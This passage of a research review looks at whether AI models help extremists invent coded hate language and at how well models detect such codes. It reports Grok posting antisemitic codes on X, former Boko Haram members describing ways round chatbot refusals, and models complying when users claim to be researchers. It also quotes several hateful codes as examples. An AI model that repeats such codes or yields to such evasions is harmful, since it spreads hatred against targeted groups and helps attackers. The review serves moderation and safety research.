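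Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the number of AI agents in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. Compared with those in an all-human group, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike with three agents and 23 per cent less alike with eight. With 18 agents, they were about as alike as with three.

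In the group with eight agents, the agents also had more than their share of influence on the final vocabulary, scoring 61 per cent on a measure where 50 per cent means equal influence per head. People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought a machine had written it, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but readers of an anonymous forum would often be unable to tell.

These results are a weak basis for predictions about real groups. Judging by the number of participants, there was only one group at each of these levels, so part of the difference could come from who happened to be in it. The people were also strangers with no shared history and nothing at stake. But the experiment does show how automated accounts might affect a code just by taking part in the conversation, without anyone asking a model to invent one.

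### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared the terms people coined with a language model to those people coined without one. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether models speed up coinage. The experiments also didn't study real in-groups or whether new terms caught on in real use.

Such a trial would be hard to justify with hateful content. Researchers would have to ask people to invent new ways of demeaning a group, and if the most successful codes leaked, anyone could use them. Committed extremists would be the most realistic participants, but the trial would give them practice and perhaps better codes. Ordinary volunteers would have to work with hateful material, and would lack the background knowledge that extremist codes depend on.

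Measuring whether people adopt the terms would be worse, because researchers would have to release them on a live platform. The people the terms target would not have agreed to take part, and nobody could withdraw a term once it had spread. Researchers could publish their overall results and keep the terms secret, but other teams would struggle to check the work.

A harmless version could use groups of friends or gaming club members, who already share jokes, and have them talk about invented animals. Each group would try to agree on names that its own members understand and a panel of outsiders doesn't. Researchers would randomly assign each group to work with a language model, with a list of random words or with no help. Comparing the model groups with the list groups would show whether the model offers anything beyond a quick supply of possible names.

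The researchers would time how long groups took to invent names separately from how long they took to learn them, since a model might shorten only one. A week later they would take away the model and the list, check how many members still used the names, and bring in newcomers to see how quickly they learned them. They would also record how soon the outsiders understood the names. If the groups with a model invented names faster but took just as long to learn them, inventing names would not be the slow step.

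Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Members of a group influence one another, so each group counts as a single observation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions, researchers would need about 64 groups in each. With four people to a group and three conditions, that makes 768 participants. The participants would not be at risk of losing accounts or trying to impress a movement, so the trial could measure how much time a model saves a group of friends but not whether extremists would bother to use one.

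## Field reports and tests of public models

Researchers have seen extremists make pictures, videos and songs with AI, and former members of a jihadist group have described asking chatbots for help with bombs and battle plans. None of the researchers reports extremists adopting a term that a model invented. However, most were studying something else, usually in public posts, where a private request to a chatbot would not appear.

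### AI pictures and videos

The broadest field study is *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*, which VOX-Pol (2026) produced with the Christchurch Call Foundation, a body that combats terrorist content online. The researchers compared how four kinds of extremist use AI tools: Salafi-jihadists, the violent extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and "nihilistic" networks, which tend to celebrate violence for its own sake.

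Two of the researchers, Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, summarise the findings on pictures and videos in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026). All four kinds of extremist made pictures and videos, but for different purposes. Jihadist supporters mostly avoided gore, which can set off moderation systems, and human faces, which Salafi Islam forbids depicting. They preferred symbols such as lions, lion cubs and horses, which recall catchphrases from Islamic State's official propaganda. They typically added religious chants or other elements so that followers would interpret the pictures correctly.

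Supporters can easily deny that a lion is a code, but it only works as one for people who know Islamic State's propaganda. The added chants suggest that the supporters who made the pictures did not expect every follower to recognise the reference. They used the AI tool to create a new image of a lion, but relied on a meaning that the group had already taught them.

Other supporters made landscape images that concealed the face of a jihadist leader. Like broken text, the images disguise existing content and don't require viewers to learn a vocabulary, though viewers must still know who the man is.

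People on the extreme right used AI to illustrate coded Holocaust denial and antisemitic conspiracy theories. They also put well-known terrorists into cute or everyday scenes, often with the number of people each had murdered. In one, the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 rides a child's pink bike, and anyone who doesn't recognise him just sees a stranger. Some of these pictures and videos received many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok.

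Macdonald and Czerwinsky argue that such banal scenes are harder for companies to detect. In the second part of *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) add that AI-made extremist content often falls below the threshold for removal because many moderation rules focus on obvious names, slogans and direct incitement. One of their recommendations is that developers test their models separately for each kind of extremist.

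These findings on pictures and videos come from material that extremists chose to share. The researchers could not see the prompts used to produce the pictures, or what else people had asked for.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found a similar use of AI among younger jihadist supporters. Its *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) investigates and, for the first time, classifies online communities around jihadist groups. "Slop Jihad" is ISD's name for low-quality propaganda that supporters make partly or wholly with AI. They put jihadist preachers and attackers into popular formats, such as dance videos and the filters that fans use for clips of celebrities, and make cartoon versions of official propaganda.

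The formats come from mainstream social media, so viewers are already familiar with them. This could bring jihadist symbols to people who would never open an official Islamic State video. But a study of how propaganda looks is unlikely to detect a chatbot's contribution to its wording.

German monitors looked at Instagram in the second quarter of 2026. Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) describes individual accounts from three milieus. A far-right account with 24,000 followers used AI images of proud, blond Germans to promote "remigration", a far-right term for mass deportation. An Islamist account with about 1,600 followers posted animated videos of a large resistance movement. After the government banned a prominent Islamist group in November 2025, many groups renamed their channels or moved to new ones.

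The third account, which spreads conspiracy theories, had over 410,000 followers. It repeatedly posted a comic-style diagram, presumably made with AI, explaining the "chemtrails" theory that powerful people poison the public from aircraft. Other posts showed confident, clever-looking people in tinfoil hats, turning a common insult for conspiracy theorists into a compliment.

The tinfoil hats come fairly close to giving an old expression a new meaning. But the account did this openly, and groups have often adopted insults without AI. The diagram is more relevant to coded language because it explains ideas to newcomers. An account could explain a set of codes in the same way, and its followers would not need to know that AI had drawn the picture.

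The monitors chose accounts as illustrations, so they can't say how common such posts are. They also had to presume that AI had made many of the images, sometimes from their appearance alone. Still, researchers who look for traces of AI will find pictures much more easily than vocabulary, because a picture may contain visible signs of AI and a single word doesn't.

### What former fighters described

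Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, avoided this problem by interviewing former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 of them, from both main factions. Juelich dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). She had worked on the group for almost a decade by then, but she says in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk.

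The former members said the factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The factions had asked for help identifying captured weapons, designing explosives, planning attacks and working out afterwards what had gone wrong. One former member told Juelich, according to ADF Magazine, that people could type a question or speak it. When a chatbot refused, trained users tried to get around the refusal or switched accounts.

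Both factions had specialist AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to commanders or the unit and received answers back. Foreign jihadists had trained selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

Very little of this was visible from outside. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that foreign operatives had trained members on laptops with encryption software and a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Former members described using AI for propaganda, but also for bombs and battle plans, which someone who followed only the group's propaganda would have missed. Until Juelich's study, the prevailing view was that jihadists had been slow to adopt AI and used it mainly for propaganda.

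HSToday's detailed account of the findings doesn't mention coded language. It does list operational security (keeping plans and communications secret) among the uses of AI. That could include coded language, but none of the examples involves it.

An armed group could adopt a model's code words more easily than an internet forum could, because a commander can order fighters to learn a list. The words wouldn't need a joke, a news event or a popular influencer to catch on. The code would be useful for messages within the group and might never appear in public. But a commander can also write a short word list without a chatbot, so the chatbot would save little time.

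The former members interviewed could describe only what they saw before they left, and they may have misremembered or exaggerated it. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. All 27 interviewees came from one movement, so their accounts do not show how common such use is among extremists elsewhere.

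### Old codes in AI songs

Far-right users have put existing codes into songs made with Suno, a program that turns a request of up to 200 characters into a track with vocals in less than a minute. ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* describes songs that users had shared on 4chan, Telegram and other sites. One was about "ZOG", short for "Zionist Occupied Government", an established code for the claim that Jews control the US government. Its lyrics slightly altered the acronym and used "the juice" for "the Jews". Another threatened "globalists".

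The altered acronym comes closest to a new term, but ADL doesn't say whether the user or Suno wrote it. A user seems more likely, because people were also putting codes and misspellings in their requests to get past Suno's filter, and sharing tips online for doing so. If so, Suno didn't invent the disguised spelling, but its filter gave people a reason to, much as Instagram's blocked hashtags had.

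Lopes (2024), in *Melodies of Malice*, studied threads on 4chan's politics board in which users made hateful music together, and found thousands of posts on the subject. Users had ChatGPT or Bing AI help write the lyrics for many of the songs. Few wrote their own, because that took more effort and often gave worse results. When one beginner was unhappy with a song, a more experienced user suggested ChatGPT for help with "lyrics or rhymes".

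The users in these threads seem to have enjoyed making songs together while leaving most of the writing to chatbots. They still chose the subject, compared versions and decided which songs to share. This weakens the argument that people who enjoy inventing coded jokes together would not want a model's help.

A chatbot could also coin a term without anyone asking it to. Someone who asks for a rhyme for a hateful song might get an odd phrase, enjoy its sound and reuse it. Neither the user nor a researcher would necessarily think of this as inventing a code. Lopes reports no such case and does not count how many songs used a chatbot's words.

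In 2025, ADL researchers tested video generators from Google, OpenAI and a smaller company, Hedra, with hateful requests. Each tool produced a video at least 40 per cent of the time. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, so the test shows what a determined user could get from the tools rather than how extremists had used them. ADL's survey of coded phrases and emoji from the same year provides some evidence of actual use, since it includes AI pictures of people attacking menorahs with fire extinguishers.

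A code in a new medium is still an old code if viewers or listeners can understand it from what they already know. Someone who knows the antisemitic meaning of "globalists" will understand it in a song without further explanation, and the same is true of the fire extinguisher. AI only gave people another way to repeat these codes.

A new medium can still affect whether people adopt coded language. Lopes found that users made versions of the same lyrics in several genres, planned to upload songs to YouTube and encouraged one another to boost them with likes and comments. Some celebrated when their material appeared on mainstream sites. A catchy song could teach an old code to people who would never visit 4chan, but nobody has measured whether listeners later used the words.

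### Why the missing case is weak evidence

Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, lists translation, propaganda, attack planning and misinformation among extremists' new uses of AI. Neves doesn't list coining terms, and the field studies don't report it either. Extremists may rarely ask models for new codes, which would fit the case histories, in which people hardly needed help. Or they may ask, and the researchers had no way of finding out.

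The company that runs a chatbot may be able to read its conversations, but outside researchers usually can't. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice discuss a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The attacker had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police, but the company had not done so. OpenAI therefore knew about worrying conversations that nobody outside the company had seen. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there may be no company that can see the conversation.

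A company is also much less likely to notice a short request for a nickname than a plan for a shooting. Even if reviewers saw the request, they might not recognise its purpose, and they would not know whether anyone later used the answer.

Once someone posts the word, nothing links it to the model. To show that a chatbot coined it, a researcher would need the original conversation, evidence that the word was not already in use, and posts showing that it spread from that user to other people. A confession from the user would help, but people on anonymous forums often lie about how a joke began. If the word failed to catch on, probably nobody would investigate it.

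Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers studied 20 new codes and that chatbots had coined two of them. If researchers could trace a chatbot's role in only 5 per cent of such cases, they would have a 90 per cent chance of missing both. If they could trace it in 80 per cent, that chance would fall to 4 per cent. The lack of a recorded case is therefore useful evidence against chatbot involvement only if researchers can usually trace it. The real tracing rate is probably much closer to 5 per cent than to 80.

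The 4chan music threads are a partial exception. Users there openly shared their requests, named the chatbots they used and gave one another advice. If they had often used chatbots to invent codes, some of them would probably have boasted about it. If researchers had searched the threads and found no such boasts, that would be modest evidence against frequent use on that board, at least up to late 2024. But Lopes studied how users made music and got past filters, and did not set out to trace where each coded word came from.

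Boko Haram is the best example of why researchers shouldn't infer much from this lack of evidence. Observers had underestimated the group's use of AI because they could see its propaganda but not its laptops. The case shows that online monitoring can miss extensive, organised use of AI for years, and one person asking a chatbot for one word would leave much less to find. It doesn't make it likely that extremists are secretly coining terms with chatbots.

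### Tests of whether models will help

Several groups have tested public models by posing as terrorists. These tests can show whether a model would help an extremist, but not whether any extremist has asked for help.

In July 2026 a London-based charity published a benchmark, or standard test, of 27 models. The questions came from real terrorist uses of AI, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Hadley, who directs the benchmark, explains in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that anyone could download 23 of the models. Other people had deliberately removed the safety training from two of these.

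The testers asked each question in English, accepted only one answer, and did not try again after a refusal. They used three versions of every question. In one the user openly wanted to cause harm, in another the user gave no harmful purpose, and in the third the user claimed to be a researcher.

The testers scored whether a model refused and whether its answer gave "uplift", meaning useful help beyond what a competent person could find through a web search in a similar amount of time. They judged uplift by running equivalent searches and comparing the results with the model's answer. For explosives and for chemical, biological or radioactive weapons, they also considered whether the answer was accurate, since a confident but wrong answer would not help anyone.

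About a third of the answers provided uplift. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of cases they first refused but then helped anyway. When the user claimed to be a researcher, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent, although the technical request was the same. The two models without safety training complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, did best.

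Hadley counts nearly 2,500 graded responses, while the figure in the press release is almost 2,500 prompts. Hadley's count is more likely to be right, because giving 2,500 prompts to each of 27 models would have produced 67,500 responses. The test covered 26 kinds of misuse, so if the responses were spread evenly, each model gave only three or four answers about each kind. That is enough for an overall picture but too few for a reliable score on any one kind of misuse.

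Neither account mentions a question about inventing, explaining or using coded language. The test covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, so a later test could still include the subject. Models complied with about two-thirds of requests in a group that included operational security, but Hadley does not say whether any of these requests involved disguised wording.

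The scoring method would also need to change to measure coinage. A newly invented word can't turn up in a web search, so the current method would always count it as uplift, even if it was useless. It would be better to compare it with words that people invent in the same few minutes, as in the proposed trial with groups of friends.

Refusals may also be a poor guide. A question about explosives is usually recognizable as dangerous, but a request for a new word may sound harmless if the user leaves out the purpose. The benchmark showed that changing the stated purpose can more than double compliance. Wu and Sun's experiments with slang also suggest this, since GPT-4o wrote terms for taboo subjects when they supplied the meanings.

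More recent models still help with some dangerous requests. Juelich reports that on 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published its own test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. Safety training that fails to stop a model from planning an attack may not reliably stop it from suggesting a coded insult either. But safety training is uneven, so results for one subject are a weak basis for predicting another. The models in the July benchmark refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives and guns.

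### Grok repeats the codes

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to use antisemitic codes without being asked to invent anything. It did so publicly on X, where its account answers users who mention it. On 8 July it replied to posts by pointing out Jewish-sounding surnames and adding "every damn time", a version of a phrase that antisemites use to suggest that Jews are to blame for whatever has gone wrong. When users asked what it meant, Grok connected the phrase to "noticing" patterns. It also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

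None of this was new. "Noticing" was already an established code, and Mecha-Hitler is an enemy in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. The name became a widely shared joke after Grok used it, which shows how quickly a chatbot's words can spread in strange enough circumstances. But most people repeated it to mock Grok or xAI, and it had no hidden meaning.

Grok repeated the phrases on X, which has hundreds of millions of users, and explained them to people who asked. Both actions help a code to spread. Nobody seems to have measured whether people on X used the phrases more often afterwards, and the heavy news coverage would make Grok's influence hard to isolate.

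xAI deleted posts and temporarily limited Grok's replies. On 12 July it apologised and blamed an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself. For about 16 hours, it said, old code had made Grok too responsive to posts by X users, including extremist ones. The instructions in that code told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. A few days earlier, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. It removed that line on the day of the posts.

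The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A chatbot that copies the tone of the people around it will pick up their codes. But the instructions did not contain the codes, so Grok must have learned them from its training data or found them in posts on X, and it was able to use them in suitable places. Such knowledge is not unusual in a language model, as GPT-3 had shown years earlier, but Grok used it more readily during those 16 hours.

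After the episode, xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new instructions. In January 2026 ADL released a comparison of how well six models recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist content, and Grok came last. ADL ran the tests in the months after xAI's changes, and xAI has released newer versions of Grok since then. The tests measured how Grok responded to hateful material that testers gave it, so its low score doesn't mean that it had gone back to posting codes on X unprompted.

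## Tests of automatic detection

A language model that can use a code, as Grok did with "noticing", could also explain it to a moderator. Moderators need help with three tasks: recognising a code that is already on a list, deciding whether a writer used a listed word in its coded sense, and discovering a code that nobody has listed. Models are fairly good at explaining codes and at separating coded uses from innocent ones. They are much worse at discovering unlisted codes, a task that would become more urgent if people coined them faster.

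### Recognising a listed code

In the first large test, in 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the hidden meanings of the terms in their glossary. They worded each request in 12 ways, and one of them read all 5,760 answers. Only 8.5 per cent of the answers were right when the request neither defined a dog whistle nor hinted at a secret meaning, but 54 per cent were right when it did both. GPT-3 explained 80 per cent of the dog whistles correctly at least once, but a moderator who didn't already know the meaning could not have told which of the 12 answers to believe.

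When the researchers asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles, it produced 69 per cent of the glossary's formal terms, the kind politicians use, but only 13 per cent of the slang from internet forums. The only symbol it listed was the triple parentheses. If it learned the codes mainly from articles that exposed them, it would have been least useful for the newest ones.

Extremist forums also use many more in-group terms than a glossary of well-known dog whistles contains. To test models on these terms, de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts for *IYKYK* (2025) from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and an incel forum. Specialists in the two groups' rhetoric judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum. They accepted 1,401 of the incel forum's words as in-group language and 399 of Stormfront's.

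Seven models then sorted the same words. The best, Meta's Llama-3.3, reached an F1 of 0.80 for the incel forum and 0.64 for Stormfront. The incel words were easier partly because 570 of them reuse a few word parts, such as "maxx" and "cel". Without those words, the best score for the incel forum fell to 0.71.

Llama-3.3 also had to define words that the specialists had accepted. It got 45 per cent of the incel terms right when given only the word and a general definition of in-group language, and 90 per cent when given full instructions and ten posts containing the word. The second figure was lower for Stormfront, at 74 per cent, because users there rely more on acronyms and symbols, and the sentence around an acronym rarely reveals what the letters stand for.

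This is good evidence that models can help outsiders read an unfamiliar code without any retraining. But some of the posts dated from as far back as 2018, so Llama-3.3 may have seen many of the terms in training. In the Korean study, commercial models usually couldn't define words newer than their training data, even from an example sentence. Example posts can also mislead. All ten posts for one transphobic term used the word in its ordinary sense, to mean a helicopter. Many of the incel terms also signal membership rather than hide a meaning, which probably makes them easier to decode than a dog whistle.

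De Kock and colleagues point out that developers usually remove toxic text from training data so that models won't imitate it, but this may also make models worse at understanding extremists. So they trained a smaller model further on about 18 million of the forum posts. Its F1 score for grading how radical a text was rose by as much as five points, to 0.62. Posts from the incel forum helped even though the test was mostly jihadist and alt-right material.

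### Telling a coded use from an innocent one

"Soy" usually means a bean, but some people on the right use it to mock liberal men as weak. A moderator who knows both meanings still has to decide which one a writer intended. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could make this distinction.

The first test used 100 sentences, half of which contained a coded term. GPT-4 judged 85 per cent of them correctly without seeing any examples, compared with 67 per cent for 62 people recruited online. Finding the coded term and explaining it was harder. Google's Gemini did best, with 74 per cent of its definitions correct after it had seen some examples, while the recruits managed 47 per cent even though they could choose from a list. The recruits were not experts, so the comparison shows that models can beat ordinary readers but not whether they can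 beat trained monitors.

The researchers then made the task easier by giving GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences, and asking which sentences used the coded meaning. They ran each request several times and kept only the answers that never changed. On 124 hand-labelled examples, about 96 per cent of GPT-4's consistent "coded" labels were correct.

Next, they applied the method to more than 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained a term from the glossary of Mendelsohn and colleagues. GPT-4 consistently marked 16,550 as coded, or at most one in six. The others were innocent or doubtful. A blocklist of the same terms would therefore have produced mostly false alarms, even though the Reddit posts came from 45 controversial forums.

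When the team checked 400 of the 16,550 passages by hand, precision was 85 per cent, down from 96 per cent in the small test. It rises to 89 per cent if uses with a hateful meaning other than the one in the glossary count as correct. Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to a prejudice without endorsing it. In one, a member of Congress warned in 2001 that the campaign against terrorism might become a war on Islam.

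Discarding every answer that changed also lowered recall. This is acceptable for collecting clear examples, but a moderator can't ignore the doubtful posts, which are probably the ones whose writers could most plausibly deny a hateful meaning.

Models can also be misled by a word's offensive reputation. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 English words, such as "snowflake", that have gained a derogatory meaning while keeping an ordinary one. Citing earlier work, they warn that models tend to assume a word that is offensive today always was. To avoid this, they hid the word and showed the model only its dictionary definitions. A moderator can't do this with a live post, so a model may mistake a literal use of "snowflake" for a derogatory one.

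Franzese and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers lost more than 10 to 15 points of F1 on posts written long after their training data. This decline occurred before chatbots became widespread, so a similar decline today is not in itself evidence that language models are creating new codes.

### Finding codes nobody has listed

Researchers usually test discovery by hiding part of a list of known codes and checking whether a program can find the hidden part. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) introduced the FETCH benchmark, in which a program receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles those posts contain, called seed terms. The program has to find the other four-fifths.

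The tests use three collections of posts. The first has about 16,000 Reddit posts from Silent Signals, each containing a dog whistle. The second has about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right, and the third has 7 million tweets. The main score, F0.5, is like F1 but gives more weight to precision, because a person has to check every suggestion.

Earlier systems did very badly. The best, Word2Vec, learns which words appear in similar contexts and suggests those closest to the seed terms. It scored 5.9 out of 100 on Reddit, 1.9 on Gab and 2.5 on Twitter. Other systems removed a known code from a sentence and predicted what else could fill the gap, and none scored much above 2.

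Sasse and colleagues also built a system of their own, EarShot, which works in three steps:

1. It converts every post into an embedding and stores the results in a database that can search by similarity.
2. For each post that contains a seed term, it retrieves the most similar other post, which may express the same idea in different words.
3. It extracts possible codes from the retrieved posts. In the direct version, a language model reads the posts and lists any dog whistles. In the filtered version, a classifier or language model first discards posts that seem harmless, and a simpler program then picks out keywords.

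The table gives the better version's results for each collection, which was the direct version on Reddit and the filtered one elsewhere.

| Collection | Best earlier system (F0.5) | EarShot (F0.5) | EarShot's precision | EarShot's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 20% | 56% |
| Gab | 1.9 | 5.7 | 15% | 1.7% |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10% | 1.5% |

EarShot beat the earlier systems everywhere, but on Twitter it missed more than 98 per cent of the hidden terms. The direct version found 60 per cent of them, but fewer than one in 100 of its suggestions was a real dog whistle.

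Even the Twitter collection was easier than Twitter itself, because the researchers built it from 6 million tweets without a known dog whistle and 1 million with one, a far higher share than a live feed would contain. The models might also have seen the glossary during training. However, EarShot used small, freely available models that are now old, and larger ones might do considerably better. The scoring also counted real dog whistles as mistakes if they were missing from the glossary, even though the purpose is to find such terms.

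None of the systems found dog whistles written as emoji. They also missed phrases with many ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve", and had trouble with recent terms. In the filtered version, the hate speech classifier tended to keep posts with open slurs, so on Gab the system mostly found words that any moderator would already know.

### From 659 posts to 38 suspicious phrases

In *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, the American University team (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) looked for unlisted codes on a much smaller scale. They started with 16 antisemitic seed terms, such as "New World Order", and 659 posts containing them from lightly moderated platforms.

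A program extracted phrases of two or three words and scored each one higher if it was prominent in one post but rare in the others. From the phrases that scored above average, it kept the 200 most frequent. It then removed duplicates, seed terms and, because the aim was to find codes, any phrase with an openly Jewish reference, which left 94 phrases.

To see which of these phrases might be antisemitic, the researchers compared their contexts with those of the seed terms. They first trained BERT, a language model, on another 56,000 posts so it would know the vocabulary. The model then produced an embedding for the words around each phrase, and the program calculated how similar this was, on average, to the embeddings for 14 of the seed terms. It made this comparison with ten different amounts of surrounding text. The program classified a phrase as antisemitic if it was more similar than the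 median phrase in at least nine of the ten comparisons.

By the team's own standard, 29 of the 94 phrases were antisemitic. The best version of the program flagged 38 phrases, including 24 of the 29, for a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.72. Its correct flags included "FEMA camps", which was not in the glossaries the team consulted and comes from a conspiracy theory that the US emergency agency plans to imprison citizens. It also wrongly flagged phrases such as "big part".

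The score was far higher than EarShot's, but the task was much easier. The program judged 94 phrases from posts that people had collected because they contained antisemitic terms, whereas EarShot searched as many as 7 million posts. The recall of 0.83 also leaves out any code that the earlier steps had dropped. Those steps excluded all single words, so the program could not have found "noticing" or "goyslop". The team also seems to have chosen the nine-out-of-ten rule because it worked best on these phrases, which would inflate the result.

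Kikkisetti and colleagues also report that knowing the codes greatly improves ordinary detection. A classifier that read whole sentences reached an F1 of 0.86 on 132 posts, and combining it with one that focused on known codes raised this to 0.96. The combined figure is hard to believe. The team counted a post as antisemitic if either classifier flagged it, and the one that focused on codes had wrongly flagged about 33 of the 37 harmless posts. The combination should therefore have wrongly flagged at least as many, but its reported precision of 0.92 implies only about eight such errors.

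### Newer models and a list of disguises

Detection has improved with newer models, at least for disguised language in general. Firoozfar and colleagues had two people label 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, written between October 2025 and May 2026. Three language models then classified each post by whether it contained a coded expression, with and without a description of the 11 ways people hide meaning.

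| Model | Accuracy without the list | Accuracy with the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

Two conventional classifiers, trained on labelled posts, reached about 68 per cent accuracy. Answering "no code" every time would have been right for 55 per cent of the posts. The content of the list mattered, since two of the four older lists the researchers tried made GPT-5.4 slightly less accurate than no list.

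These posts cover coded language of all kinds, including talk about sex and drugs, and nobody labelled them as extremist or harmless. The 84 per cent accuracy therefore measures how often a model correctly judged whether a post contained any code, not how well it detected extremist codes. A model could also judge a post correctly without finding or understanding the coded words. With the list, GPT-5.4 picked out 62 per cent of the individual expressions, up from 48 per cent without it, but its precision fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

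With the list, GPT-5.4 caught 94 per cent of posts with altered spellings. It did worst, at 71 per cent, on posts using existing signs to which a community has given a new meaning. Many dog whistles work this way. Without the list, GPT-5.4 caught only 56 per cent of the posts using such signs.

Performance also depends on language and subject. On 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, about half of them coded, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 58 per cent without the list and 70 per cent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 72 per cent without the list and 81 per cent with it. In English, GPT-5.4 with the list did slightly better, so someone choosing a model to moderate several languages could not have predicted the Chinese results from the English ones.

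### Hate speech written by models

If models wrote hateful posts that detectors could not recognise, extremists would have less need for codes. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 statements that six language models had written about 34 identity groups. Three people labelled the statements, 3,641 of them as hateful. The best detector reached an F1 of 0.86 and Perspective API reached 0.82, so detectors trained mostly on human writing still worked fairly well.

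The detectors did much worse on GPT-4's statements than on GPT-3.5's. Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.62, mainly because it flagged harmless statements as hateful. It correctly cleared only 46 per cent of GPT-4's harmless statements, which often contained swearing, compared with 82 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Its overall score implies that it caught nearly all of GPT-4's hateful statements, so the drop doesn't show that newer models write hate speech that is harder to catch.

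*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with nine models. GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models now produced no hateful statements, while GPT-3.5 produced 455, down from 1,079. But a small, freely downloadable model from the French company Mistral produced 1,253 in 1,836 attempts, more than any other model. Better safeguards at one company therefore make little difference to someone who can switch models.

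The replication also used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as a detector. Without special training for the task, it matched the best specialised detector on the original statements, with an F1 of 0.865. It was much less reliable for some groups than for others, with an F1 of 0.96 for statements about Christians but about 0.75 for those about Asian people and 0.76 for those about Black people. It too made more false alarms than misses, labelling 748 harmless statements as hateful and 270 hateful ones as harmless.

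The models in both studies responded to simple requests for statements about named groups, so the results mostly concern open hatred. They don't show how well detectors would handle coded language that a model had invented.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Coded posts are far rarer in ordinary feeds than in the collection that Firoozfar and colleagues used. Suppose that one post in 1,000 is coded, and that a detector correctly flags 84 per cent of coded posts (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly leaves alone 84 per cent of the others (its specificity). These rates are close to GPT-5.4's average performance with the list.

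Out of 100,000 posts, 100 are coded, and the detector catches 84 of them. It also wrongly flags 16 per cent of the other 99,900, or 15,984 posts. Only 84 of the 16,068 flagged posts are coded, or about 0.5 per cent. A moderator would have to read about 190 flagged posts to find one that is coded, and that code might have nothing to do with extremism.

The same detector looks very different depending on where somebody uses it:

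| Share of posts that are coded | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 45% (the test collection) | 81% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 0.35% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

Researchers have rarely measured what share of posts contain coded language. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of US restaurants and found coded language in 19, or 0.35 per cent. Most of these reviewers were presumably hiding complaints about the food from the owner. The share of posts with extremist codes could be higher or lower, and it surely varies widely between platforms.

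The example may understate the detector's specificity. Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately included many posts with suspicious-looking terms, whereas an ordinary feed is full of posts that no detector would mistake for a code. But even if the detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of innocent posts, about 8 per cent of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,200 innocent posts.

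Checking the flagged posts with a second detector that had the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.5 to 2.7 per cent, even if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. Two similar language models would probably misclassify many of the same posts. The second check would also miss 16 per cent of the real codes that the first had caught.

A monitoring group has an easier job than a large platform because it can look where codes are common. On a forum where one post in ten is coded, more than a third of the flagged posts would really be coded, so an analyst could manage to check them all. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend their method for initial screening, not for removing posts automatically.

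### Who gains from better models

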